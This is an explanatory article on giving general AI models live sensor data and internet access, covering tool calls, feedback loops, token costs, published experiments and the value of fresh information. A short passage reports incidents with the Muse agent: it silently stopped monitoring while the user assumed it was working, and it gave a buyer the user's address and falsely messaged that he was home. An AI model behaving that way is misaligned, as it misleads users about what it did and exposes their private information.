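# Live sensor data and real-time internet access in general AI systems: uses, risks and limits

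## What a live feed adds to a trained model

A live feed is data about the present state of the world that reaches an artificial intelligence (AI) model while people are using it. The data may come from a sensor such as a pressure gauge or a camera, from a household or industrial device, or from the internet. Developers first train general AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, without a live feed, on a fixed body of recorded text, images and other material. Companies have connected these models to web search, email accounts and home appliances so that their output can depend on what is happening now. Many of these connections also let a model take actions, such as sending a message, spending money or switching on a device.

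### What training fixes

A general model is a very large mathematical function. Dou, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) in the Internet of Things (IoT)*, describe the analysis of device data as a function that maps an input x to an output y. With a wearable health monitor, x would be the wearer's vital signs and y could be a yes-or-no indicator of a heart attack. For present purposes it helps to write one more quantity into the function:

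$y = f_w(x)$

Here x is all the input the model has when it produces an answer, y is the answer, and w is the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine how inputs turn into outputs. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, had 175 billion weights.

Training sets a model's weights, usually in two stages. In pre-training, a language model predicts what comes next in stretches of text, and the training software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this across an enormous quantity of data. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to fit the model to particular tasks. After release, the weights normally stay fixed, and the model uses the same ones for every user's question.

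A model's training data contain nothing from after its knowledge cutoff, so a model with a January cutoff has no information in its weights about a flood in February. Most facts about the present would be missing even with a later cutoff, because they never enter a training set. For example, nobody publishes the water level in one town's storage tank at four in the morning. If asked for that level, a model without a live feed can decline to answer or give a figure typical for such a tank, which may look just like a real reading.

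### Context, retrieval and tool calls

A trained model receives information from after its training through its input, usually called the context. The context consists of the user's question, the conversation so far, the developer's instructions, and any documents, images or readings that software has added. New information in the context can change the model's answer without changing its weights.

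Retrieval is one way to fill the context. A separate program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and inserts them before the model runs. The documents can be private or newer than the model's training cutoff.

A tool call lets the model's output determine what data enters its context. The developer first lists the available tools in the context, with the inputs each one accepts. When an answer needs outside data, the model can output a short structured request, such as one for the current reading of a named gauge. Ordinary software outside the model carries out the request and adds the result to the context. The model then runs again on the longer context and either makes another request or answers. The model only produces text, so its effect on the world depends on what the surrounding software does with that text. A request to read a valve's position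 has the same form as a request to change it, so moving from observing to acting is a small technical step.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (July 2025) describes an early consumer example, an agent that could, among other things, check a user's calendar and brief them on upcoming client meetings using recent news. Such a request would take at least one call to the calendar, news searches for each client, and a final run to write the briefing. The Decoder listed the agent's tools as two web browsers, a terminal for typed commands, and direct access to APIs, which let programs exchange requests.

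### Reading a feed and learning from it

Reading a feed changes x in the formula, while learning from it changes w. A model that has read a month of pressure data is no better at interpreting pressure data the next day unless someone keeps the old readings in its context or trains it on them. Data in the context affects only the answers produced with that context, whereas what the model learns affects every answer it gives to anyone, and no one can simply look up the relevant weight and erase it.

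In commercial assistants, a feature called memory blurs the difference between a model reading information and being trained on it. Muse, a personal assistant Meta launched in September 2026, can use a detail its user mentioned only once, and according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the user can tell it to forget specific things. Memory of this sort is normally a store of notes that software adds back to the context when they seem relevant, so the model is still reading them. On its help pages, OpenAI also treats memory and web search separately from its setting for model training.

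Live data in a model's context can also affect the weights of a later model, because a company may collect what its model read and train the next one on it. Meta lets Muse users opt out of this. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default and lets people on personal plans opt out, according to Reuters' *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*.

### Four degrees of connection

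A hypothetical town of 20,000 people has a water utility with one treatment plant, one large storage tank, a few pumps and dozens of motorised valves. Sensors report tank level, flow, pressure and chlorine. The utility starts using a general AI model as an adviser. One night, residents on the east side complain that their taps barely run.

Without a feed, the duty engineer types in the complaint and the model works only from its weights and that message. It can list the common causes (a burst main, a closed valve, a failed pump, a faulty gauge) and suggest a sensible order for checking them. This is useful, particularly to an inexperienced engineer, but the model would give the same answer for any town on any night.

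With **lookup on request**, the utility gives the model read access, meaning permission to obtain data from its systems. When the engineer asks the same question, tool calls return an east-side pressure well below normal and a normal tank level. The model also retrieves a maintenance note from Tuesday saying that a crew closed valve 14 for a repair, and it finds no record that anyone reopened it. Its answer can now reflect conditions in this town tonight, but the readings cover only the moment of the request, and the model doesn't check them until someone asks.

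With a **continuous stream**, readings keep arriving whether or not anyone has a question. Software runs the language model repeatedly, either on a schedule or whenever a value crosses a threshold, because the model does not take in a continuous signal itself. Each run puts fresh readings in the context, as text, images or other encodings. In the town, the model could alert the engineer to the pressure drop on Tuesday afternoon, hours before the first complaint, but it still could not move a valve.

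A model with a **stream and control of actuators** can act on the physical world. Actuators are devices that change it on command, such as valves, motors or switches. If the utility adds write access (permission to change something in a system), the model's output can reopen valve 14 directly. AI safety researchers would call the valve connection an affordance, a means of affecting the world, and would distinguish it from the permissions that govern how the model may use it.

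The degrees do not have to come in this order. A utility could let a model operate a valve using only occasional lookups. This would be worse than either of the arrangements it combines, because the model could act at any moment on information that is hours out of date.

### The closed loop

A system that has both a live feed and control of a device can work in a closed loop, in which it acts, senses the result and acts again on what it sensed. The household thermostat is the usual example. Schneier points out in *Click Here to Kill Everybody* that the purpose of a smart thermostat is to control the furnace and the air conditioner, not to record the temperature.

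Feedback from a live sensor can limit the effect of a wrong forecast, even if the model never identifies the cause of the error. Suppose the town's tank should hold 1,000 cubic metres and the model expects the town to draw 50 cubic metres an hour. Without feedback, the model keeps the inflow at 50. If the town in fact draws 60, the tank loses 10 cubic metres every hour and is 100 short after ten hours. Now suppose the model reads the level once an hour and sets the inflow to 50 plus half the current shortfall. After the first hour the tank is 10 short, so the inflow rises to 55. After the second it is 15 short, and the inflow rises to 57.5. The shortfall levels off at 20, where the additional inflow matches the additional demand.

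Feedback can also make things worse. If the model adds two and a half times the shortfall instead of half, the tank goes from 10 short to 5 over, then 17.5 short, then about 16 over, in swings that keep growing. This happens only because the system reacts too strongly to the readings, since every reading is correct and the valve works correctly.

A float in a cistern can do all of this without a language model, but a general model adds breadth. Dou and colleagues note that established approaches to device data need a new model, trained from scratch, for each problem, whereas a model with broad pre-training can adapt to many. The utility's model can consider a falling tank level alongside a repair log, a weather forecast and a resident's phone call, and choose among quite different responses. It might therefore replace the engineer who would otherwise have read the log, which is a larger change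 than replacing the float.

A feedback loop can also run through a person. If an engineer reads the model's advice and turns a valve by hand, the next readings still reflect that advice. The loop is slower than if the model controlled the valve directly, and the engineer can refuse the advice.

### The world-sized robot, and how much of it exists

The idea that connected devices form one large machine that senses and acts is older than today's language models. In *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot* (2016), the security technologist Bruce Schneier compared sensors to the eyes and ears of the internet, actuators to its hands and feet, and the computing in between to its brain. Since a robot is classically defined as something that senses, thinks and acts, he argued that people were building a world-sized robot, mostly without noticing. It has no single body, because its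 sensors and actuators are spread through the environment and the processing happens elsewhere.

At the end of 2023, Schneier returned to the idea and gave language models the "thinking" role. He considered them especially good at dealing with systems that people had designed for other people, and he predicted that developers would begin connecting them to both sensors and actuators in 2024. He expected the first uses to be small, such as summarizing emails, arguing with customer service and booking travel. Later, thermostats would track who is in which room and negotiate with the power company. Much later, buildings would become nodes in vast networks.

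The small start has happened, somewhat later than his date for a mass market. In 2025, the user still initiated every task for ChatGPT agent, Isa Fulford, one of its developers, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. She added that in future the agent should also do things unasked. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, runs on the user's own computer and takes actions without a prompt (Krebs on Security, 2026). Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw and gave Muse access to email, payments, health and smart-home apps, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026). OpenAI followed on 29 September 2026 with its own always-on agents, called dots.

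Muse and Dots use the same kind of model as a chatbot. Unlike chatbots, agents run in a loop, which lets them take steps while the user is not looking, according to Grantham-Philips's Associated Press article *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026). Each product has its own computer in the cloud. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, and returns when something changes or when it needs approval. The user decides whether Muse can only read email or also send it. Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps but do their unprompted background research through read-only connections, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026).

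It is less certain how continuous these streams are in practice. In the week of the launch, a Meta employee who had asked Muse to watch for tickets that sell out quickly found that it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and silently ignored other errors. A stream that fails this way is worse than lookup on request, because the user still assumes that something is watching. An agent can also act without sensing the situation it is acting in. Grantham-Philips describes a Toronto man, Matt Robb, whose Muse agreed to a sale for him, gave the buyer his home address and then messaged "Yep, I'm here!" when the buyer arrived. Robb was not there, and Muse apparently had no reading to base the message on.

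Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, the company's AI assistant, in about six weeks and that roughly a quarter used it daily, according to Mynavi News' *Meta「Muse」に音声対話と動くアバター 会話中もバックグラウンドで作業* (2026). The most common use was shopping, so for now the typical feed is probably a web page or an inbox rather than a physical sensor. The video avatar Meta added in November receives the user's voice but no video of them, according to Kumari's *Meta's personal AI assistant Muse arrives on Apple, Android smartwatches* (2026). Meta plans a version for its smart glasses that will answer questions about the wearer's surroundings.

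Very large numbers of sensors and actuators already exist for such agents to use. The market research firm IoT Analytics (2026) counted 21.1 billion connected devices at the end of 2025, 45% of them in businesses. IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025) gives the firm's count for 2024 as 18.5 billion and its forecast for 2030 as 39 billion. Saunders and Kasujee (2026), in *IoT forecast*, expect only 8.4 billion connections by 2034, well under half of what IoT Analytics counted for 2025. A gap that wide must come mostly from different definitions of what to count. Neither figure measures how many devices a general model can reach, which is surely a small fraction.

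In homes, at least, that fraction could grow with little effort. In November 2026, the device platform Tuya (2026) released an add-on that connects Muse to the lights, air conditioners, cameras and sensors in a user's Tuya account with a single access key. Tuya says a user can ask whether the bedroom light is on, request an alert when conditions change, or tell Muse to dim the lamps. Before sending any command, the add-on reads a standard description of the device that lists which values the agent may read, which it may change, and within what range.

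## How sensor readings reach a general model

Readings from a pressure gauge on the town's east side pass through a chain of ordinary software before they reach a language model, and nearly every step discards information or changes its form.

### The path of one reading

Pressure in a water main varies continuously, but the gauge's electronics sample it at intervals, say once a second. A surge that lasts half a second can fall between two samples. The sampling rate needed depends on the process being measured. Varol, Kołodziej and colleagues (2026) sampled the air in university rooms once a second in *Enabling Cloud-Level Accuracy in Edge AI through IoT Data Preprocessing*. The heart recordings that Xu, Han and colleagues (2023) gave to language models in *Penetrative AI* contain 360 samples a second.

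Each sample then needs a time stamp. Suppose a crew closes valve 14 at 14:00:00 and the pressure falls five seconds later. If the gauge's clock runs a minute slow, the record puts the fall at 13:59:05, before the valve closed. A model that reads both entries may therefore wrongly rule out the valve as the cause.

Next, cleaning software converts units, fills gaps and removes impossible values. The trouble is that a fault and an emergency can produce the same number. Zero pressure may mean a dead gauge or a burst main, so a rule that deletes zeros may delete the most important reading of the year. It is safer to mark odd values and pass them on. One common mark is the z-score, which expresses how far a reading d lies from the recent mean μ in units of the standard deviation σ:

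$z = \frac{d - \mu}{\sigma}$

If the pressure averages 4 bar with a standard deviation of 0.1, a reading of 3.2 has a z-score of −8, and the software can label it anomalous without removing it.

Compression usually discards the most data. A phone's motion sensor can produce 6,000 numbers in ten seconds. Xu and colleagues used Android's built-in step detector to reduce them to one short line giving the steps per minute.

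A further rule determines whether the software calls the model at all. Sofat and Sodhi (2026), in *Beyond Thresholds*, spell out such a rule for refrigerated milk in transit. Their software estimates the milk's remaining shelf life from its temperature history, divides the remaining travel time by that shelf life to get a ratio r, and computes a risk score:

$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(10r - 1)}}$

The design calls a language model (Microsoft's Phi-4) every four hours, and also when R exceeds 0.6, which happens once the rest of the journey would use up about 14% of the shelf life.

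Phi-4 then receives a text description of the shelf life, the current rate of spoilage, the uncertainty, the risk, the route and the value of the load, along with three retrieved reference documents. It returns an explanation, a ranked list of actions and a confidence score. The five possible actions include keeping to the route, diverting to a nearer depot and changing the refrigeration setting. Separate software removes any that the vehicles, contracts or storage space do not allow, and sends the highest-ranked remaining action to the logistics system. In a purely advisory system, a person would do this instead.

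The last step is logging. A useful log records the original reading, the exact text that reached the model, the model's output, the command and the device's confirmation, each with a timestamp. Without the text that reached the model, an investigator cannot tell whether the model misread the pressure or never received it.

### How much of a stream fits

Language models process text in tokens, which are short chunks of characters, and one sensor reading usually takes several. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, 720 heart readings took about 5,100 tokens, or about seven each. *SensorLM* (Zhang, Ayush and colleagues, 2025) puts one day of data from one person's smartwatch at over 200,000 tokens. The data has 26 measurements for each of the day's 1,440 minutes, so each measurement takes slightly more than five tokens.

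If each reading takes five tokens, a utility that reads 1,000 sensors once a second produces 5,000 tokens a second, or 432 million a day. A context of one million tokens would hold the last 200 seconds of readings, with no room left for an engineer's question or the repair log.

A context ten times larger would still cover only 33 minutes. With the original context, reading each sensor once a minute extends coverage to 200 minutes, and hourly averages reduce a whole day to 120,000 tokens, which fits easily. But if the pressure drops from 4 bar to 2 for ten seconds, the one-minute average falls to 3.67 bar, which an attentive reader might notice, while the hourly average falls only to 3.99, which nobody would notice. Keeping each hour's minimum as well as its average would record the drop while adding only five tokens per sensor per hour.

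So software outside the model largely determines what the model can know about the plant, and whoever writes that software must judge in advance which events matter. In Sofat and Sodhi's example, a conventional alarm set at 8 °C does not sound when milk travels at 6.5 °C for 48 hours, although they calculate that the milk keeps for only 96 hours at that temperature, against 160 at 4 °C. If the model ran only when that alarm sounded, it would never run on this shipment. Their risk score avoids the problem by using the temperature history, but it may call the model too often. In the simulated journeys r lies between roughly 0.25 and 0.35, which puts R between 0.82 and 0.92, so the rule would call the model almost every time. Their experiments do not settle whether the score works as a filter, because each simulated run made a single decision at hour 24.

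*A Survey of Foundation Models for IoT* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2025) groups the ways of connecting general models to devices into prompt-based, training-based and agent-based methods. These correspond roughly to writing readings out as text, training an encoder for them, and letting the model query devices through tools.

### Readings written out as text

The easiest way to give a model sensor readings is as text, since any language model accepts it and an engineer can check the prompt against the gauge. In 2023, Xu and colleagues tried this with both summaries of the readings and the raw numbers.

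To test summaries of sensor data, the researchers made 165 recordings with an Android phone and described each to GPT-4 in three lines: the step rate, the number and strength of satellite signals, and the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks. GPT-4 correctly identified whether the user was moving in every case. It correctly identified whether the user was indoors or outdoors 88% of the time, and 94% after the researchers added some expert knowledge and one worked example. It also inferred from network names that a user was probably in a Hong Kong shopping centre, which a step counter could not do because it requires general knowledge.

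The raw data were five-second heart recordings, reduced to 72 readings a second, in which GPT-4 had to find the heartbeats. With only a description of what a beat looks like, GPT-4 misjudged the heart rate by an average of 82 beats a minute. A detailed procedure raised the error slightly, to 92. Adding one worked example to the procedure cut it to 1.56, but a second example raised it to 4.80. GPT-4's best result beat the best of five standard signal-processing algorithms, which had an error of 3.60 on five-second recordings. The same family of algorithms reached 0.37 with 30-second recordings. GPT-4 could not make the same gain from longer recordings, because it failed more often as their length approached ten seconds.

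GPT-4 is now very old, but Varol and colleagues provide a more recent test. They asked ten models yes-or-no questions about air quality and thermal comfort in three rooms and three cities, with 240 questions for each location. Five were small models running on a laptop and five were commercial cloud models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every prompt listed the acceptable range for each measurement. The plainest version added only the raw readings. A richer version stated in words how each reading compared with its range, for instance that a pollutant exceeded its upper limit by 20%. The richest also included summary flags, such as one marking the air as unsafe. They tested each version both by asking for a direct answer and by requiring the model to write out its reasoning in a fixed format first.

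| Indoor questions | Raw readings | Comparisons in words | Comparisons and flags | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop models, direct answer | 50.9% | 71.5% | 81.7% | 0.22 s |
| Laptop models, written reasoning | 57.0% | 67.9% | 78.8% | 3.59 s |
| Cloud models, direct answer | 74.5% | 74.3% | 88.6% | 1.41 s |
| Cloud models, written reasoning | 62.0% | 62.9% | 76.6% | 2.72 s |

With raw readings, the laptop models did about as well as chance at checking numbers against limits given in the prompt. The rise from 51% to 82% mostly shows that small models are better at reading off a stated conclusion than at working it out, because Varol and colleagues generated the correct answers from the same limits that the sentences and flags refer to. For a question about air quality alone, the flag is practically the answer. Given the type of each question, the software that wrote the flags could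 have answered all of them.

Even with the flags, the laptop models got almost one question in five wrong. Individual models also varied widely around the averages. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 97.4% indoors on a laptop, while GPT-5.4, the most expensive model in the test, scored 74.7%. Written reasoning often lowered accuracy. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 90.4% to 52.6% indoors across the three versions, and in many of the errors the researchers inspected, a model correctly identified a breach of the limits and then gave the opposite answer. Another model wrote that an ozone level of 63.45 exceeded a limit of 120. These models had to fit their reasoning into a prescribed format, so the result probably does not apply to models trained to reason at length before answering.

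### A trained encoder

An encoder is a neural network that converts raw data into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In *Sensor2Text* (2024), a sensor encoder merges several kinds of data from wearable sensors into one vector, and a language decoder uses that vector and the user's question to write the reply. The readings never become text, so they do not use up five tokens each.

The encoder first has to learn which signals go with which words, and sensor data rarely come with descriptions. Zhang and colleagues, at Google, generated the descriptions automatically. They took 59.7 million hours of Fitbit and Pixel Watch data from more than 103,000 people and wrote captions of three kinds: basic statistics, such as the mean heart rate; trends and spikes; and events, such as an outdoor bike ride from minute 550 to minute 561. They then trained their model, SensorLM, to give each day's recording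 a vector close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. For recording i, with sensor vector s and caption vector v, one part of the training loss is:

$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(s_i, v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(s_i, v_j)/\tau)}$

Here sim measures how similar two vectors are, and τ is a constant that controls how much weight the loss gives to wrong captions that closely match the recording. The loss shrinks as the recording becomes more similar to its own caption, in the numerator, and less similar to the captions of other recordings, in the denominator. A second term does the same for each caption, comparing it with the recordings, and a separate loss trains the model to write the caption word by word.

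In the main test, models had to identify which of 20 activities a recording contained, without any training on labelled examples of the task. SensorLM's AUROC was 0.84. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a true example above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3, two general models that received the same data as a table, scored 0.51 and 0.50. Both are well behind today's models, so the gap may have narrowed. SensorLM also performed less well than 0.84 suggests. Its balanced accuracy, which is its average accuracy across the activities, was 31%, where guessing would give 5%. When it only had to distinguish activities that involve travelling from stationary ones, its AUROC was 0.61, barely above Gemini's 0.55.

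The content of the captions made a large difference. Training on captions that described only events gave a score of 0.71 on the 20 activities. Adding trends raised it to 0.84, but adding statistics as well lowered it to 0.66. Statistics alone gave 0.51, no better than guessing. The encoder apparently connects signals only with the kinds of things its captions mention, so writing captions involves much the same choices as writing a filter.

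SensorLM is closer to a specialised model than a general one, and Zhang and colleagues tested it only on particular wearables. A water utility with a mix of gauges, pumps and valves would need its own paired data, and it has far less than 59.7 million hours. *Sensor2Text* reduces the need for such data by transferring what a model has already learned from images and video. With either approach, the engineer can no longer check what the model received, because people can't interpret a vector as they can a line of text.

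### An agent that queries devices

With tools, the model can request the readings it needs. To investigate the complaint from the east side, it might request an hour of one-minute pressure averages from one gauge, which takes 300 tokens. Twelve such requests take 3,600 tokens, while the full stream from all 1,000 sensors for that hour would take 18 million. Wei and colleagues count the ability to request information among the main advantages of agents, since a model that only receives a prompt cannot gather more when the prompt is ambiguous.

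However, a rule or a person must start the agent before it queries the east-side gauge. If the utility stores only hourly averages, no query will recover the ten-second drop, because tools let the model choose only among the data that the earlier steps kept.

Each query also requires another run of the model. Varol and colleagues measured 1.4 seconds for a one-word answer from the cloud. At that speed, five requests in a row take at least seven seconds, plus the time the devices need to respond.

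*AutoIOT* (2025) has the language model write a program instead. The program runs locally and processes the full stream, so the data need not be reduced to fit the model's context or sent to a distant server. Developers can also read the program before they use it. This approach seems to suit high-volume sensors better than repeated calls to the model, as long as someone can specify the task in advance. However, the model uses its general knowledge to write the program, not to interpret readings as they arrive, so an event that the program does not cover goes unnoticed unless the program passes odd cases back to the model.

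*Agentic IoT* (2026), a survey of agents in connected devices by Sevinç, Türkoğlu and Kök, proposes a shared safety module that checks every tool call against operating limits before a device acts on it. The cold-chain design has a similar check between Phi-4's recommendation and the delivery network.

### Where simpler methods do as well or better

Sofat and Sodhi report that their system picked the best action in 99.5% of simulated cases, but in only 45.5% when they removed the language model. They call the model the decisive difference, but their other comparisons make this hard to accept.

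The 45.5% comes from replacing Phi-4 with fixed rules that often intervened when no action was necessary. Three other baselines kept every truck on its route and scored 90.9%, because that was the right choice in ten of the eleven test configurations. A plain optimisation program, which calculated the value of each of the five actions and chose the highest, scored 100%. That score was almost guaranteed, because the researchers used much the same calculation to define the best action, but it means a language model could at most tie with a short program on this task. The model also didn't clearly save milk. With it, 14.5% of loads spoiled, compared with 14.3% to 16.6% for the five baselines, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

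Phi-4 did contribute explanations, which the optimiser cannot produce. Food microbiologists, logistics engineers and a regulatory specialist judged 83% of a sample of 200 explanations causally correct, and the share fell to 62% when the model had no retrieved documents. The experiment was a simulation, so a field trial would be needed to show whether operators make better decisions with these explanations.

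The heart-rate test and SensorLM's lead over general models both suggest that specialised methods are better for some tasks. Wei and colleagues also find that language models often underperform specialised modules in object detection, wireless capacity allocation and numerical reasoning. If a task has a fixed input and either a known formula or plenty of labelled data, the specialised method is usually more accurate and almost always cheaper. General models do better when the input is a mixture that nobody planned for, such as a phone's step rate, satellite signals and Wi-Fi names. For the water utility, this suggests using ordinary software to calculate pressures and giving the language model the results together with the repair log.

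### Delay and cost

In Varol and colleagues' test, the cloud models took about 1.4 seconds to answer yes or no. The laptop models took 0.22 seconds, or about 3.6 seconds when they wrote out their reasoning. These delays don't matter for the town's storage tank, which loses about four litres in 1.4 seconds when demand exceeds inflow by 10 cubic metres an hour. But on a conveyor belt moving at two metres a second, a faulty part travels 2.8 metres before a cloud model answers, and more than seven metres before a laptop model answers with written reasoning.

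Delay can also destabilise a closed loop that would otherwise work. Take the hourly tank controller again, with the same demand, but let it add one and a half times the shortfall to the inflow. With up-to-date readings, the shortfall settles at about 7 cubic metres. If every reading reaches the controller one hour late, the tank goes from 10 short to 20 short, 15 short, 5 over and 17.5 over, and two hours later it is 36 short, with the swings still growing. Writing s for the shortfall and g for the multiplier, the two cases are:

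$s_{n+1} = s_n + 10 - g\,s_n \quad \text{(current reading)}$

$s_{n+1} = s_n + 10 - g\,s_{n-1} \quad \text{(one step late)}$

With current readings, the loop settles for any correction strength g between 0 and 2, but a delay of one step halves the upper limit to 1. The effect depends on the delay relative to the time between actions, so a 1.4-second answer is harmless in an hourly loop but more than a full step late in a loop that acts every second.

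Cost favors the same approach. At the list prices that Varol and colleagues recorded in June 2026, a thousand short indoor questions cost between $0.09 and $1.07 in the cloud. On the laptop, Phi-4-mini answered them for less than a tenth of a cent in electricity, not counting the price of the laptop. Asking GPT-5.4 one such question every second would cost about $92 a day. Having it read the utility's 432 million daily tokens once would cost $1,080, at $2.50 per million. If it reread the latest 200 seconds of data every second, to respond to each new reading in context, it would cost $216,000 a day before any discount for repeated text.

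Sevinç and colleagues describe an architecture that follows from these limits. Small programs on the devices react within milliseconds, nearby servers coordinate groups of devices over seconds, and large models in the cloud spend minutes or hours on overall plans. Readings and logs pass up through these layers, and goals and commands pass back down. In the town, a simple controller at each pump would hold the pressure at a target, and the general model would occasionally change the target. If the model's answer came late or the internet connection failed, the controller would keep holding the last target it received.

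## How much fresh data improves a decision

A sensor reading is worth paying for only if it might change what someone does. Decision theorists measure this with the value of information, which is how much the information lowers the expected cost of the best choice. The engineer Ronald Howard developed the calculation in 1966 as a way to price information before buying it. The water utility could use it to decide whether to install a sensor that detects burst pipes.

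### The value of a burst sensor

Suppose there is a 2% chance on any night that a main on the east side has burst. A burst costs 1,000 if nobody responds. Closing a valve costs 10 and prevents the whole loss. Without a sensor, leaving the valve open costs an average of 20 a night (2% of 1,000), so the utility does better to close it every night for 10, even though a burst is unlikely.

The utility could add a sensor that sounds an alarm on 95% of nights with a burst and 5% of nights without one. If it closes the valve only when the alarm sounds, it does so on 6.8% of nights (1.9% real bursts and 4.9% false alarms), at an average cost of 0.68 a night. The sensor misses one burst in 20, which adds an average of 1.00 a night and brings the total to 1.68. The sensor is therefore worth 8.32 a night.

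Only 28% of the alarms mean a burst, but closing the valve is still right, because it pays off whenever the chance of a burst is above 1% (10 divided by 1,000). After a silent night the chance is about 0.1%, so the valve can stay open. In general, if C(a) is the cost of action a and e is a possible reading, the value of information is:

$V = \min_a \mathbb{E}[C(a)] - \sum_e P(e)\,\min_a \mathbb{E}[C(a) \mid e]$

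A perfect sensor would cut the cost to 0.20, since the utility would close the valve only on the 2% of nights with a burst. It would be worth 9.80, so the imperfect sensor already provides 85% of the value of a perfect one. A sensor with the same false alarm rate that catches fewer than 53% of bursts is worth nothing. Even when it gave no alarm, the chance of a burst would be above 1%, so the utility should close the valve anyway.

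A sensor's value depends as much on the model reading it as on the sensor itself. In Varol and colleagues' test, small laptop models got almost one question in five wrong even when the prompt stated the relevant conclusion. If a model mistakes an alarm for silence, or silence for an alarm, one time in five, the sensor in effect catches 77% of bursts and has a false alarm rate of 23%. The cost then rises to 7.01, and the sensor's value falls from 8.32 to 2.99.

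### Trusting a silent sensor

In 1967, I. J. Good proved that, under Leonard Savage's 1954 decision theory, a coherent decision maker never expects to gain by ignoring free evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. The decision maker can still make the same choice after seeing the evidence, so seeing it cannot make the expected outcome worse. It makes the expected outcome better if some possible evidence would change the choice.

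Good's proof assumes that the decision maker learns the evidence for certain. That covers a noisy sensor, since the engineer can be certain that the alarm sounded without being certain of a burst. It doesn't cover a model that looks at a blurred photograph of the control panel and is 70% sure that the alarm light is on. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to this kind of evidence. The updating rule he used, due to Richard Jeffrey, weights each possibility by how likely it now seems:

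$P(\text{burst}) = 0.7 \times 0.279 + 0.3 \times 0.001 \approx 0.196$

A 20% chance of a burst is far above the 1% threshold, so the model should recommend closing the valve. Even doubtful evidence therefore has zero or positive expected value.

But suppose the sensor's battery dies, or an attacker blocks its alarm, and the utility goes on trusting it. The utility gets no alarm, leaves the valve open every night and pays 20, twice what it would pay with no sensor. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which is about the cost the decision maker expects, using its own probabilities. The utility expects to pay 1.68 because it believes the sensor catches 95% of bursts, but its actual bill depends on how many the sensor really catches.

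So the guarantee holds only if the agent knows how reliable its feed is. In a comment on the LessWrong essay *Value of Information*, a graduate student in operations research similarly argues that such calculations assume a complete and unbiased model of the situation, since anyone who knew of a bias would already have corrected for it. Good's argument also assumes that looking does no harm, which is false when the system's own actions alter later readings.

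The agent should still rely on the sensor if it only mildly suspects that the sensor is dead. If it puts the chance of that at q, relying on the sensor has an expected cost of 1.68(1 − q) + 20q, which stays below the cost of closing the valve every night, 10, until q reaches about 45%. This assumes that the sensor is no more likely to fail on a night with a burst. If half of all bursts also cut the sensor's power, it catches only 47.5% of them, and relying on it costs about 11.1, which is more than closing the valve every night.

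A cheap remedy is to have the sensor send a heartbeat, a short message every few minutes confirming that it is working. When the heartbeat stops, the utility can go back to closing the valve at a cost of 10 instead of unknowingly paying 20. Muse apparently had no such signal when it silently stopped checking for tickets.

### Why faster updates can be staler

A working sensor can also mislead if its readings arrive late. Engineers measure staleness by the age of information, which is the time since the sensor took the newest reading the decision maker has received. This age grows until a newer reading arrives, then drops to the time that reading spent in transit.

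Kaul, Yates and Gruteser asked in a 2012 paper how often a source should send updates to keep the average age of its data as low as possible. Sending more often doesn't always help. If a system processes readings one at a time, in order, a fast sender builds up a queue, and each new reading waits behind older ones that nobody needs any more.

For the simplest such queue, in which both the gaps between readings and the processing times vary randomly, the average age is:

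$\Delta = \frac{1}{\mu}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\rho} + \frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho}\right)$

Here μ is the number of readings the processor can handle per second, and ρ is the load, or the sending rate divided by μ. The first term is the processing time. The second is the average gap between readings, which shrinks as the sender speeds up. The third comes from waiting in the queue and grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

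Suppose every pressure reading goes through a cloud model that takes 1.4 seconds on average, the delay Varol and colleagues measured for a direct answer.

| Load ρ | One reading every | Average age in units of 1/μ | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 s | 11.0 | 15.4 s |
| 0.5 | 2.8 s | 3.5 | 4.9 s |
| 0.9 | 1.6 s | 10.2 | 14.3 s |
| 0.99 | 1.4 s | 100.0 | 140 s |

Readings are freshest at a load near 0.53, which leaves the model idle almost half the time. At a load of 0.9, readings are about as old as when the sensor sends only one every 14 seconds, and the utility pays for nine times as many model runs. The problem gets harder when sensors share a processor, because a sensor that sends too often delays the others' readings. Two later papers, *The Age of Information* (2016) and *Timely Updates By Multiple Sources* (2020), cover systems with several sources.

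Much of this waste can be avoided by letting each new reading interrupt the processing of the previous one. Under the same assumptions, the third term then disappears, and the average age at a load of 0.9 falls from 14.3 seconds to about 3. But this depends on processing times being random. A model that always takes exactly 1.4 seconds and is interrupted every second never finishes. It's usually safer to let the model finish and then give it only the newest reading.

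How much the age of a reading matters depends on how fast the situation changes. If the damage from a burst builds up evenly to 1,000 over ten hours, each hour of delay adds 100 to the cost of every burst the sensor catches, or 1.90 to the cost of the average night. A delay of 14 seconds adds less than 0.01. Once the delay reaches about 4.4 hours, the sensor has no value, and the utility should go back to closing the valve every night.

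### What sensing adds to control

The value of information depends on costs, so it differs from one decision to the next. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a limit that holds whatever the costs are. It concerns entropy, a measure of disorder or uncertainty. If a system is in state x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is:

$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$

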